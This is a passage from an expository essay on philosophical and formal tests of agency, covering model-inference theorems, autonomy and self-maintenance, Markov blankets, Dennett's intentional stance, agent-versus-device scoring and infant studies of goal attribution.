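
### Success with many goals

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Its laws do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal may have several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

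From such a policy, an observer can calculate the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

To see how, imagine a robot in front of a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The robot can achieve its goal either by raising its left arm and then opening the door at most k times in ten pushes, or by raising its right arm and then opening the door more than k times. When k is 6, a perfect robot raises its right arm, because the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times. When k is 7, it raises its left arm, because the door has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times. An observer who sees only which arm goes up can therefore estimate p, the door's chance of opening on each push, as 7 ÷ 10.

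More pushes allow a finer estimate. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and if δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.15. A hundred pushes make a goal of depth 201, and the limit falls to about 0.05.

Goals that take only one step have no such consequence. To choose the door that is more likely to open, an agent needs to know which door that is, but not how likely either is to open. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind place no limits on the probabilities. Passing the second test is therefore not enough to infer that a system has a model, because a system can prepare for the next event without knowing how probable it is.

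They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about δ. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result concerns what the policy contains, and Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It also doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, which include every natural environment. Applying the result to simple organisms is difficult for a more basic reason, which is that nobody can ask a bacterium to choose between two ten-step goals.

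Together, the two theorems imply that coping with new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent that can predict how the lamp and the switch will change may achieve any goal involving them without knowing which affects the other, but it needs to know this once someone starts to interfere with them.

### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo and colleagues removed almost all the assumptions, but their conclusion is weaker. They describe an agent and its environment as two coupled systems, and an observer chooses a *good set* of joint states in which the agent counts as succeeding. The agent is a good regulator if some group of joint states lies entirely inside the good set and the coupled system, once in that group, never leaves it.

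A simple thermostat meets this definition. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while the heater is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The system then cycles through four joint states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. The room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the heater is on, so an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. Likewise, the observer can interpret "off" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21.

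These beliefs also change as they should. If the heater is on and the thermometer then reads 21, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief that comes with "off" allows for 21. According to the theorem, this works for every good regulator. The proof is that the system never leaves the chosen group of joint states, so any state the environment moves to must be one that the agent's next belief allows for.

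Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as an example of a system the theorem covers. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change with each clue. Most systems fall between the two, and the theorem doesn't measure where. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer supplies the beliefs, and that another observer could assign different ones to the same system. They therefore reject the advice that Conant and Ashby drew from their own theorem, that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

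### The case of the Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that good regulation needs no representation. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms work a steam engine's valve. He contrasted it with an imaginary computer that does the same job by measuring the engine's speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and moving the valve. The governor has no such steps. Its arms and the engine's speed continuously affect each other.

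One could reply that the angle of the arms represents the speed. When the governor turns steadily, the angle θ does depend on the speed of rotation ω, according to

cos θ = g ÷ (lω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l the length of the arms. Arms half a metre long hang at about 38 degrees from the vertical when ω is 5 radians per second, and at about 57 degrees when it is 6. Van Gelder answered that this match holds only in equilibrium. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, and he thought that representation was too simple a concept to describe how the two influence each other.

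The philosopher William Bechtel objected in 1998 that the angle of the governor's arms is a representation because the valve uses it as a stand-in for the engine's speed. The lag is a weak argument against this, because a thermometer carried outdoors also takes a few minutes to adjust and still represents the temperature, though not always accurately. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had argued in 1994 that examples like the governor prove little about thinking, because the engine's speed is always there to act on the arms. Representations are most useful for dealing with things that are absent, such as next winter or an event that never happened.

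Both criticisms are compatible with the governor having no model, and van Gelder was right that it regulates without one. Its arms correspond to the present speed, but nothing in it predicts a later one. The internal model principle explains how this limits the governor. When the engine has to pull a heavier load, the valve must stay wider open, which requires the arms to hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. A simple Watt governor therefore lets the engine settle slightly below its original speed instead of removing the error completely.

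### Could a model replace the tests?

A weather-forecasting computer contains a detailed model of the atmosphere, but it does nothing to bring about one kind of weather rather than another. Having a model is therefore not enough for agency. If we count a thermostat's "beliefs" or the constant response of a regulator in a cellar as models, then requiring agents to have a model excludes almost nothing.

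The stronger theorems don't reduce the tester's work either. To infer a causal model from an agent's decisions, the tester must first establish that the agent succeeds across a huge range of changes or goals, which takes far more trials than the third test. A system that passed those trials would already have demonstrated the flexibility that finding a model was supposed to reveal.

Examining the system's internals is more promising. A tester who finds a structure that looks like a model can alter it and check whether the system's behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which Kenneth Li and others did this with a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found internal activity that corresponded to the positions of the pieces. When they changed that activity, the language model's predictions changed to fit the altered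 board, even for boards unlike any in its training.

The same method could distinguish the two room controllers. Changing the stored air pressure should change the heating in the controller that calculates a forecast, while the one with the wire has no stored pressure to change. Knowing which controller is which would help predict how each will behave if the warnings become unreliable, but it would not settle whether either is an agent. Li and colleagues trained their program to predict legal moves, not to win, so the representation of the board they found inside it is not evidence that the program was trying to achieve anything in the game.

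## Fourth test: are the boundary and the goal its own?

A delivery robot with a damaged wheel may learn to drive differently and deliver its parcels correctly again. It passes the third test, but the parcels matter only to the company that built it and to the company's customers. If the company reprogrammed it to drive in circles, the robot would overcome obstacles to that task just as well. Some theorists conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish agency, because it doesn't show whose goal a system is pursuing.

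Barandiaran and colleagues take this view. They say researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it satisfies only norms imposed from outside, such as a function its designer has told it to optimise. They argue that we have to look inside a system to find out where its norms come from.

### The three conditions

Their definition of 2009 rests on three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the boundary.
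- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this activity by norms of its own.

They apply the conditions to particular interactions, as these examples show:

| Interaction | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas fills a container | No | No | No | No |
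| Water passively enters or leaves a cell | Yes | No | Yes, if this helps the cell | No |
| A person with Parkinson's disease trembles | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A cat warms her kitten | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swims towards food under the control of its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person with Parkinson's disease is an agent when she reaches for a glass. Her tremor also comes from her body, but it isn't something she does, because no norm of hers guides it.

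Bedau proposes that a goal-directed system must do some good for someone or something. Warmth is good for the kitten, but its mother provides it, so benefiting from something is not enough to make a system an agent. It also matters who benefits, as with a thermostat, which does good for the people in the house rather than for itself.

### What makes a system the source of its activity?

One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. A cell that pumps ions out through its membrane spends its own energy, whereas a cell that bursts because water has rushed in does not. But a bird gliding towards a target is surely acting, even though it gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. The proposal would also wrongly count a tremor as an action, since the energy for it comes entirely from the person.

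Another proposal is to test statistically whether changes in a system regularly come before changes in its surroundings, since the system may then be the source of the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues object that someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, because gravity and air resistance control nearly the whole descent. The two differ only for a split second at the edge, and statistical measures would probably miss that difference unless researchers had records of many nearly identical dives and falls.

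Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a system that changes the conditions of an interaction. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment, then

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E).

These equations are symmetrical, because each side affects the other. Both also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground under the diver's feet. An agent can change some of these conditions, p, for a limited time:

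Δp = H(S).

The diver's muscles do this by taking her over the edge, after which gravity does the rest.

A cell can do the same thing by changing how easily water crosses its membrane. Suppose that water enters at a rate of p × d, where d is the difference in concentration across the membrane and p is how easily water gets through. If d is 20 and p is 0.1, water enters at a rate of 2. In passive osmosis, the cell does nothing to change this rate. If it responds to swelling by closing nine tenths of its channels, p falls to 0.01 and the rate falls to 0.2, without the cell pushing any water.

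This condition works well for the bird and the diver, but Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller often chooses what counts as a background condition and what counts as part of a system's state, as with the switches of the homeostat. If we include the channels in S, the third equation becomes part of the first. The condition also excludes rather little, since even a thermostat meets it by repeatedly changing how a room gains heat. The other two conditions therefore have to rule out most of the systems that aren't agents.

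### Systems that make themselves

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for the way a living cell continually makes its own parts. Its molecules are replaced over time, but the organisation that produces them persists.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this with a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. It runs on three reactions:

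A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A.

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that joins with others of its kind to form a membrane around the reactions. Together, the three steps turn one A and one F into two As, one W and one M. Each round replaces the A it used, adds another, and supplies a piece of membrane. If no food arrives, each A can go through the first two steps only once, so the protocell ends up with a stock of C it can't use and no new membrane to replace what decays.

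Theorists call such a system *precarious*, because its processes run down unless other processes in the system keep them going. Unlike a stone, the protocell has to keep working to continue existing, and Barandiaran finds its norms in this requirement. B has to produce M fast enough to repair the membrane. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst, but fast enough that the reactions don't stop. The protocell can fail at either task, and what counts as failure doesn't depend on an observer.

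A faulty thermostat that kept a room at 30 °C passed the first test as easily as a working one. A protocell whose membrane lets in too much water differs from the faulty thermostat because the excess water will destroy it.

Barandiaran and colleagues generalise this into a definition that doesn't mention chemistry. The system must be a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and in which each would run down on its own. It must also change its interaction with the environment in a way that helps to maintain some of those processes. A tester could apply the definition as follows:

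1. List the processes that seem relevant.
2. Stop each one in turn and see which others run down.
3. Look for a closed loop of processes that keep one another going, and take that loop as the system.
4. Check whether the system alters its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help to sustain the loop.

Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, compare a cell with a pebble on a beach. The cell's metabolism builds its membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange feeds the metabolism, which completes a loop. Flowing water shapes the pebble by carrying it along and knocking it against other stones, but the wear on the pebble does nothing to keep the water flowing, so there is no loop.

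A hurricane is harder to exclude. Its winds increase evaporation from the sea, the vapour condenses and warms the air, and the rising air draws in more wind. Each of these processes would die down without the others. Barandiaran grants that a tornado has a rudimentary self, but points out that it disappears when the weather changes and can do nothing to survive. He also contrasts the protocell with convection rolls, in which every molecule contributes in the same way and no part has a distinct role. He accepts that this difference is one of degree, since some thunderstorms have distinct parts that help to sustain the storm. The case therefore depends on the fourth step, which a hurricane apparently fails.

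### Robots and habits

Barandiaran doesn't count ordinary robots as agents because people design them, keep them going and impose the constraints they work under. Dependence on others can't be the whole reason, because a kitten depends on its mother. A better reason is that a robot's body lasts without the robot doing anything. Someone can switch it off, leave it in a cupboard for a year and find it unchanged. Most animals would die if their bodies stopped working like this, though some small ones survive being frozen or dried out.

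A robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case because it seems to meet the definition as worded. Its battery powers its movement, its movement takes it to the charging station, and charging restores the battery. This is a closed loop that would run down if any part stopped. When the battery is low, the robot keeps the loop going by changing course for the charging station.

Barandiaran and colleagues could answer with a further requirement, which they say is implicit in the definition. The regulation has to involve the whole system, and cannot come from a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the system's current state. The vacuum cleaner turns back at, say, 15 per cent charge because its manufacturer chose that number. But they leave open how to classify a reflex, which helps an animal even though its mechanism operates independently of the rest of the body. It's therefore unclear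 whether the requirement excludes the vacuum cleaner without also excluding much of what animals do.

Researchers have applied the definition to two main kinds of computer models. One kind starts from chemistry. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Fabio Mavelli simulated minimal cells with membranes made of lipids and peptides. Barandiaran cites their work for the idea that a membrane could be a minimal source of activity if it regulated the intake of food and the release of waste.

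Other models start from behaviour. *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* (Egbert, 2018) studies a simulated robot whose controller records how its sensors and motors have changed. When the robot meets a similar situation, it tends to repeat the earlier movement. Repetition strengthens the record, which weakens with disuse. A pattern of movement can therefore keep itself going, much like a habit, if it leads the robot back to the situations that trigger it.

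Egbert argues that some of these patterns count as autonomous individuals and adapt to changes in ways that help them persist. The individual here is the pattern, not the robot. Aguilera, in *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems*, similarly extends autonomy to behaviour that doesn't produce the agent's own material.

Egbert compares this adaptation with two ways bacteria might find food. A bacterium might swim towards a chemical whether or not it can use the chemical, or its swimming might depend on how well its metabolism is working. A failure to feed itself changes what the bacterium does only in the second case. The bacterium in the table is the second kind, so the definition's clearest example is narrower than it first appears.

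### Can statistics find the boundary?

Mapping every process in a system is laborious, and some researchers have hoped to find its boundary statistically. They use the Markov blanket, which for the pendulums in the second test was the beam. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside are statistically independent:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

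Some followers of Friston identify an organism's blanket with its physical boundary and say that the organism stops existing when the blanket breaks down.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, argues that this mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the system being modelled. Judea Pearl introduced the blanket in 1988 as a feature of statistical models. In a causal graph, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. The blanket depends on which variable we start from, so we have to decide what is inside before we can find the boundary.

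Friston made such a decision in a simulation of particles in a "primordial soup". He treated the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, and the particles in their blanket formed what looked like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that his graph included only electrochemical influences, although the particles also pushed one another. The forces worked only at short range, so it was unsurprising that the blanket surrounded the inside.

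Their own example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can activate the spinal neurons that make a patient's leg kick, and so can a command from the patient's brain. If we take the brain's command as the inside, the hammer is part of the patient's blanket, because both directly activate the spinal neurons. If we take the spinal neurons as the inside instead, the blanket includes the kick and anything else that could move the leg, such as someone else kicking it. The blanket also depends on how much detail we include. If we add the tendon that the hammer strikes, the tendon replaces the hammer as a direct cause.

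A blanket may still be useful evidence. The philosopher Andy Clark treats finding one as a sign that the system has some kind of boundary. But a blanket doesn't show whether the system made that boundary, because pebbles have blankets too. Van Es and Kirchhoff suggest treating an organism as a network of parts that each have a blanket and keep one another going. That would distinguish the cell from the pebble, but only because it adds the closed loop to the statistics.

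### Norms from natural selection

Natural selection is another possible source of norms besides self-maintenance, according to philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. On their view, a heart is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts did, which helped animals survive and reproduce. A heart too weak to pump is failing because it is still supposed to pump.

This is a simple account of malfunction, which theories based on self-maintenance have trouble explaining. If a part no longer helps to maintain the organism, it is unclear why it is still supposed to. Barandiaran replies that the other parts still depend on it. The protocell's other reactions need B to work at a certain rate even when it doesn't.

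The theories disagree about Pacific salmon, which stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. The journey succeeds by the standard of selection, because their ancestors reproduced this way. But it does not help maintain the salmon, so it is hard to see how it could meet a norm of self-maintenance. Most people would say that if any fish acts, a salmon leaping up a waterfall does, so the case is also a problem for the idea that goal-directed behaviour must benefit the system itself.

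Explaining norms by selection also has problems. It implies that the first protocell had no norms, because it had no ancestors, even if it worked exactly like its descendants. A tester could not tell it from a later protocell by examining both, just as nobody could tell the rock the plumber chose from one that rolled into the pipe. Selection also gives norms to things that are not agents. A heart can fail to do its job, but nobody thinks it acts. Selection may therefore explain how something can go wrong without identifying which agent, if any, is acting.

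### Burge and the whole organism

Tyler Burge's account of *primitive agency* (2009) addresses that question. He argues that agency begins before perception, belief or intention, in coordinated behaviour that serves a function and comes from the whole organism. An amoeba engulfing its food and a paramecium swimming by coordinated beating of its hairs are both acting in this sense. Digestion also serves a function, but it is a process inside the animal rather than something the animal does. The norms are standards for how well such behaviour fulfils its function, and they apply whether or not the organism can understand them.

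Burge's view fits the salmon, whose whole body takes part in the journey, and it need not count the tremor as an action. It also resembles the requirement that regulation involve the agent as a whole. But it offers little help with disputed cases. In a single cell, for example, one chemical pathway may control the swimming, and it is unclear whether the swimming then comes from the cell or only from the pathway. Burge's view also starts from organisms, so it cannot by itself show that robots and companies are not agents.

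### Does the test find agents or living things?

All the uncontroversial examples that pass the fourth test are alive, so a critic may suspect that Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency is actually a definition of life.

They deny this, holding that life is sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions to survive, but not necessary. The processes in the loop could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Some interactions of living things, such as a cell's passive osmosis, also don't count as actions. Life and agency are therefore distinct ideas, but the non-living examples are mostly models that researchers built with self-maintenance in mind, so they are weak evidence that the definition identifies agents in general.

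It is also doubtful that every agent must make its own boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an observer has to draw an agent's boundary, then another observer must draw the first observer's boundary, and so on without end. But the regress stops at any observer that makes its own boundary. That observer could draw boundaries around other things, and nothing in the argument rules out some of those things being agents.

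Precariousness is open to a similar doubt. A person whose body never needed food, rest or repair could still decide to go for a walk. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that her habits and relationships would still need upkeep, and so could be a source of norms. This reply preserves the definition but makes the norms harder to assign. A smoker's habit keeps itself going while it damages the body, so smoking a cigarette meets one norm and violates another. The definition doesn't determine which norm is the smoker's own, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave the question of several agents in one body for later work.

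The delivery robot raises a further problem, because people also pursue goals that others give them. A human courier gets her addresses from the same company, yet delivering the parcels is her own action. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms come from society, provided that the individual takes them on and is affected in some way by success or failure. The courier may lose her job if she keeps losing parcels. The company could arrange something similar for the robot by letting it recharge only after a successful delivery. The robot's continued operation would then depend on its deliveries, but this might only give the company another way to control the robot.

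## Whether agency lies in the system or in the description

The fourth test assumes that a goal either belongs to a system or doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that whether a system has a goal depends only on how well people can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called this taking the *intentional stance* towards the system. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict in this way.

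Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two others. Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, you would calculate the currents in its circuits. From the *design stance*, you would work through its program. From the intentional stance, you assume it wants to win and then look for its best move. Only this last method is fast enough to use during the game.

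### Why Dennett lets the thermostat in

The intentional stance also works for a thermostat. On this stance, as Bennett explains in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 °F, wanted it to be at 65 °F and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Anyone who reasons this way will correctly predict what happens when a window blows open.

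Dennett thought we could decide whether the thermostat is an intentional system without first settling whether it really wants anything. Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes him as saying that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not they really have beliefs, because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them. The thermostat barely meets this standard, because the rule "if it is too cold, switch on the heating" is as short as a description of its goal and predicts as much. A falling stone doesn't meet it, because even if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still need physics to explain why it falls along a parabola.

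Dennett thought that richer systems differ from the thermostat in how closely their states are tied to particular things in the world. In his essay *True Believers* (1981), he pointed out that the same control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices, so nothing in the box makes its states about temperature. If we gave the box eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear complaints and some knowledge of geography, it would suit far fewer other uses. Eventually only one interpretation would be practical, although others would remain possible in principle. Dennett saw no point in this progression at which real beliefs begin.

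Daniel Dennett argued that agency does not depend only on the observer, because whether the intentional stance predicts a system well is an objective matter. This is true even if two sets of beliefs and desires sometimes predict the system equally well. He imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone, and argued that they would miss real patterns if they never thought of people as having beliefs and desires.

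Bennett wanted a stricter condition, requiring that a goal unify behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and he doubted that physiology would reveal anything that all these movements share and other movements lack. They belong together because they are all ways of getting food. The thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

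### Comparing a goal with a fixed rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is one described by a goal that its outputs serve. If A is the probability that the goal-based descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the rule-based ones give to it, then

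P(agent) = A ÷ (A + D).

This assumes that the observer considers the two kinds of description equally likely beforehand.

They tried the method on a triangle that moves about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions take into account only the triangle's last move and what is directly ahead of it. There are 4 possible moves and 6 kinds of cell, which makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules. The method averages over these rules and over noisy versions of them, and the result is equivalent to giving each possible move the probability

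(times it has made this move in this situation + 1) ÷ (times it has been in this situation + 4).

In the agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If its first n steps were all along the shortest route to a balloon, the description with that goal gives a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next step will be too. After six such steps, the probability is 7/8, even if the triangle has just met its first wall. The device descriptions predict moves at walls only from earlier moves at walls, so at the first wall they give each of the four moves a probability of 1/4.

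The results below are negative logarithms of A and D, so a lower number means a better prediction:

| What the triangle did | Device descriptions | Agent descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Turned from one balloon to another, if agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 |
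| The same path, if agents can change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the difference was 6.85. The agent descriptions made its path e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable as the device descriptions did, so P(agent) is about 0.999. The triangle that took almost twice as many steps as necessary also counts as an agent, because its path was hard to produce with any simple rule about walls and last moves.

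The method gives the random path a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, but neither a device description nor an agent description fits it. Giving every move a probability of a quarter would score 138.6, which is better than both. The method compares only these two kinds of description, so a high probability for one may just mean that the other fits worse.

The last two rows are for the same path of the triangle. If the observer assumes that agents keep one goal, the device descriptions make the path about a trillion times as probable as the agent descriptions do. If agents can change goals, the agent descriptions make the path more probable, by an even larger factor. The result therefore depends heavily on which descriptions the observer allows.

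Orseau and colleagues' method classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. They admit it is tempting to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but think this impression fades once we know the simple rule. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals included in the method, so the experiment didn't compare that goal with the rule.

Device descriptions have a similar problem. "Work out the shortest route to the red balloon and take the next step" is also a rule from inputs to outputs. If the observer allows every rule that a computer could follow, some rules contain a complete planner, so a device description never has to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length, which would penalize such rules more heavily. An observer who prefers short rules and one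 who prefers fast rules may then disagree about whether the same system is an agent.

### Two objections from Kenton and colleagues

Kenton and colleagues object that the method can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours. Their example is a mouse that makes a single choice between left and right. Recording that choice takes one bit, and describing it in terms of a goal can't take less, even if the mouse is an excellent agent.

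They also object, using the example of the rock in the pipe, that the method considers only what a system actually does. An experimenter could partly meet both objections by moving the balloons while the triangle is on its way. A fixed rule that happened to lead to the red balloon would then start to fail, while predictions based on the goal would remain correct. Each change would also add behaviour to describe. But this would be a version of the adaptation test, with the comparison of descriptions used only to score the results.

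### A goal for every system

Knowing how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs doesn't rule out describing it by a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider a theorist who has this knowledge and looks for a goal and a set of beliefs, possibly false, that would make the system's behaviour optimal. The goal is an event that the system counts as trying to make happen at least once.

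For every deterministic system, there is provably a goal and a set of beliefs that make its behaviour the only optimal one. A music box's playing, for example, is the only optimal behaviour if we attribute to it the belief that a single wrong note would make success permanently impossible. Random behaviour can't be the only optimal one, because it mixes several deterministic behaviours that would do just as well. But it is still optimal if we attribute to the system the belief that it will succeed whatever it does.

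Requiring the beliefs to change sensibly as the system receives new information doesn't exclude such readings, because if a reading fits the system now, an updated version will fit it at the next step. The update is unusual in that the system must reason as if it had not yet succeeded. Suppose you send a friend a message by phone and can't tell whether it arrived, though there is a 90 per cent chance that it did. If it arrived, another phone message would too, but if it didn't, only a letter would. Your best choice is to send a letter, because what you do next matters only if the first message failed.

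McGregor and colleagues say their result challenges anyone who hopes, as Orseau and colleagues do, to recognise agents by their behaviour. The result rules out testing only whether some goal fits the behaviour, but we can still test whether the goal gives a shorter or more useful description. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't rank interpretations in this way, and suspect that a way to do so will come from considering the limits on what a real system can remember and compute. With limited memory, for example, the best policy can be random, and the beliefs we ascribe to a system may no longer update in the way just described.

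In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose checking a system's internal workings instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. For a particular system and POMDP, they ask whether the system's internal states can stand for beliefs about the hidden facts, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and the goal. It would be harder for a music box to pass this check for a particular problem than for an observer to find some problem that suits it, but the observer still has to choose the problem.

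### Four choices behind every verdict

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer makes such choices whenever they decide whether something is an agent. They start from the 2009 definition, which they divide into four conditions, and argue that each depends on a choice:

- *Boundary*: the physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings.
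- *Source of action*: a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down isn't the source of its movement, whereas a bird that flaps its wings is. To find the source with a causal graph, someone has to choose the variables, and an agent may appear in one graph and not in another.
- *Goal*: a thermostat that is stuck at 20 °C could have the goal of setting the room to 20 °C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to dismiss these as meaningless.
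- *Adaptation*: a system that does different things in different situations is adaptive if any change in its output counts. It isn't adaptive if only a change in its rule counts.

They call a set of these choices a *reference frame*. They conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame, and they describe the choice of frame as arbitrary.

The argument shows that "is this an agent?" is an incomplete question, but not that all ways of completing it are equally good. The population density of a city also depends on where we draw its boundary, but some boundaries are more useful than others, and a census can still get the density wrong within any of them. In physics, speed depends on the frame of reference. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and a simple rule converts one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues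 have no such rule for agency, since they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. They suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain, which returns to Dennett's approach.

All four tests depend on a frame, but to different degrees. In the first, the tester chooses the boundary, the list of states and the waiting time, and everyone who accepts these choices will see the ball roll back. In the second, the tester must also name the variable that the disturbance affects. Bacteria that form spores before they starve can therefore seem either to anticipate or to react, depending on the variable chosen.

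The third test depends more on the description because its result changes with where the tester draws the line between a system's state and its policy, as with the homeostat's switches. Drawing the line in the same place for every system in a comparison reduces this problem.

Frame-dependence is most damaging to the fourth test, because that test is meant to find a boundary and a goal that no observer supplied. When a tester stops a cell's metabolism, its membrane decays whatever the tester thinks, so the test's defenders can reply that the dependence between the two is a fact about the cell. But someone still has to decide which processes to list and how much a process has to decay before it counts as having run down, so the decision to call the resulting loop an agent, rather than some larger or smaller loop, is partly the observer's.

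### How people draw the line

People seem to take the intentional stance as early as infancy. In 1995 the psychologist György Gergely and three colleagues showed twelve-month-old infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then removed the block and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

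Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. These infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already been watching it and the straight path was new. Another group had first seen the same jump with the block off to one side, where it obstructed nothing, and showed no such preference. The difference suggests that the first group had understood the jump as a way round an obstacle and expected a direct route once the obstacle was gone.

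Later experiments mostly supported the finding but complicated it. In 1999 Gergely Csibra and others found the effect in infants of nine months but not six, and it didn't depend on seeing the shape start moving by itself. In 2005 Kamewari and others reported that infants of six and a half months expected efficient movement from a person and from a humanoid robot, but not from a box. In 2008 Csibra found the effect with a box at the same age by varying its route slightly between showings.

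Eye tracking has given a less favourable result. In 2011 Markus Paulus and others showed nine-month-olds and adults a figure that repeatedly took a long route because the short one was blocked. When the short route opened, both groups still looked ahead along the long one, as if they expected the figure to take its usual route. The two methods may measure different things. An infant could be surprised after seeing a pointless detour and still use a figure's past route to predict where it will go next.

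Adults also see goals in moving shapes. In a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around a box with an opening, and most viewers describe one triangle as chasing or bullying the others. The habit extends beyond movement. In a 2020 study, Roberts and others asked people to judge statements such as "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". People who rejected such statements when they had time to think were more likely to accept them when they had to answer within 3.2 seconds.

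These studies are good evidence about our concept of agency. Infants expected an efficient route even from things without a face or a body, and varying the route made even a box more convincing as an agent. This is close to James's idea of a fixed end with varying means, which suggests that he had noticed something basic about how people recognise agents.

The studies can't show which things are agents, because the circle in the animation had no goal. Gergely's team had drawn every movement in advance, so the circle would not have gone around a coin stuck on the screen in its path. But our mistakes about cartoons don't show that we are wrong to see cats as agents. The same tendency to see goals can be wrong in one case and right in another, so we have to examine the thing itself to find out whether it is an agent.

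### The dispute in biology

Some biologists think that colleagues who call bacteria and plants agents make the same mistake as viewers of Heider and Simmel's film. In 2025 James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, and Richard Gawne critiqued such views in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. As Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* reports, they concluded that biological agency is "a concept without a research program".

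Their main target was a 2022 paper by the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. They thought this could fill gaps in gene-focused explanations of, for example, how new traits arise.

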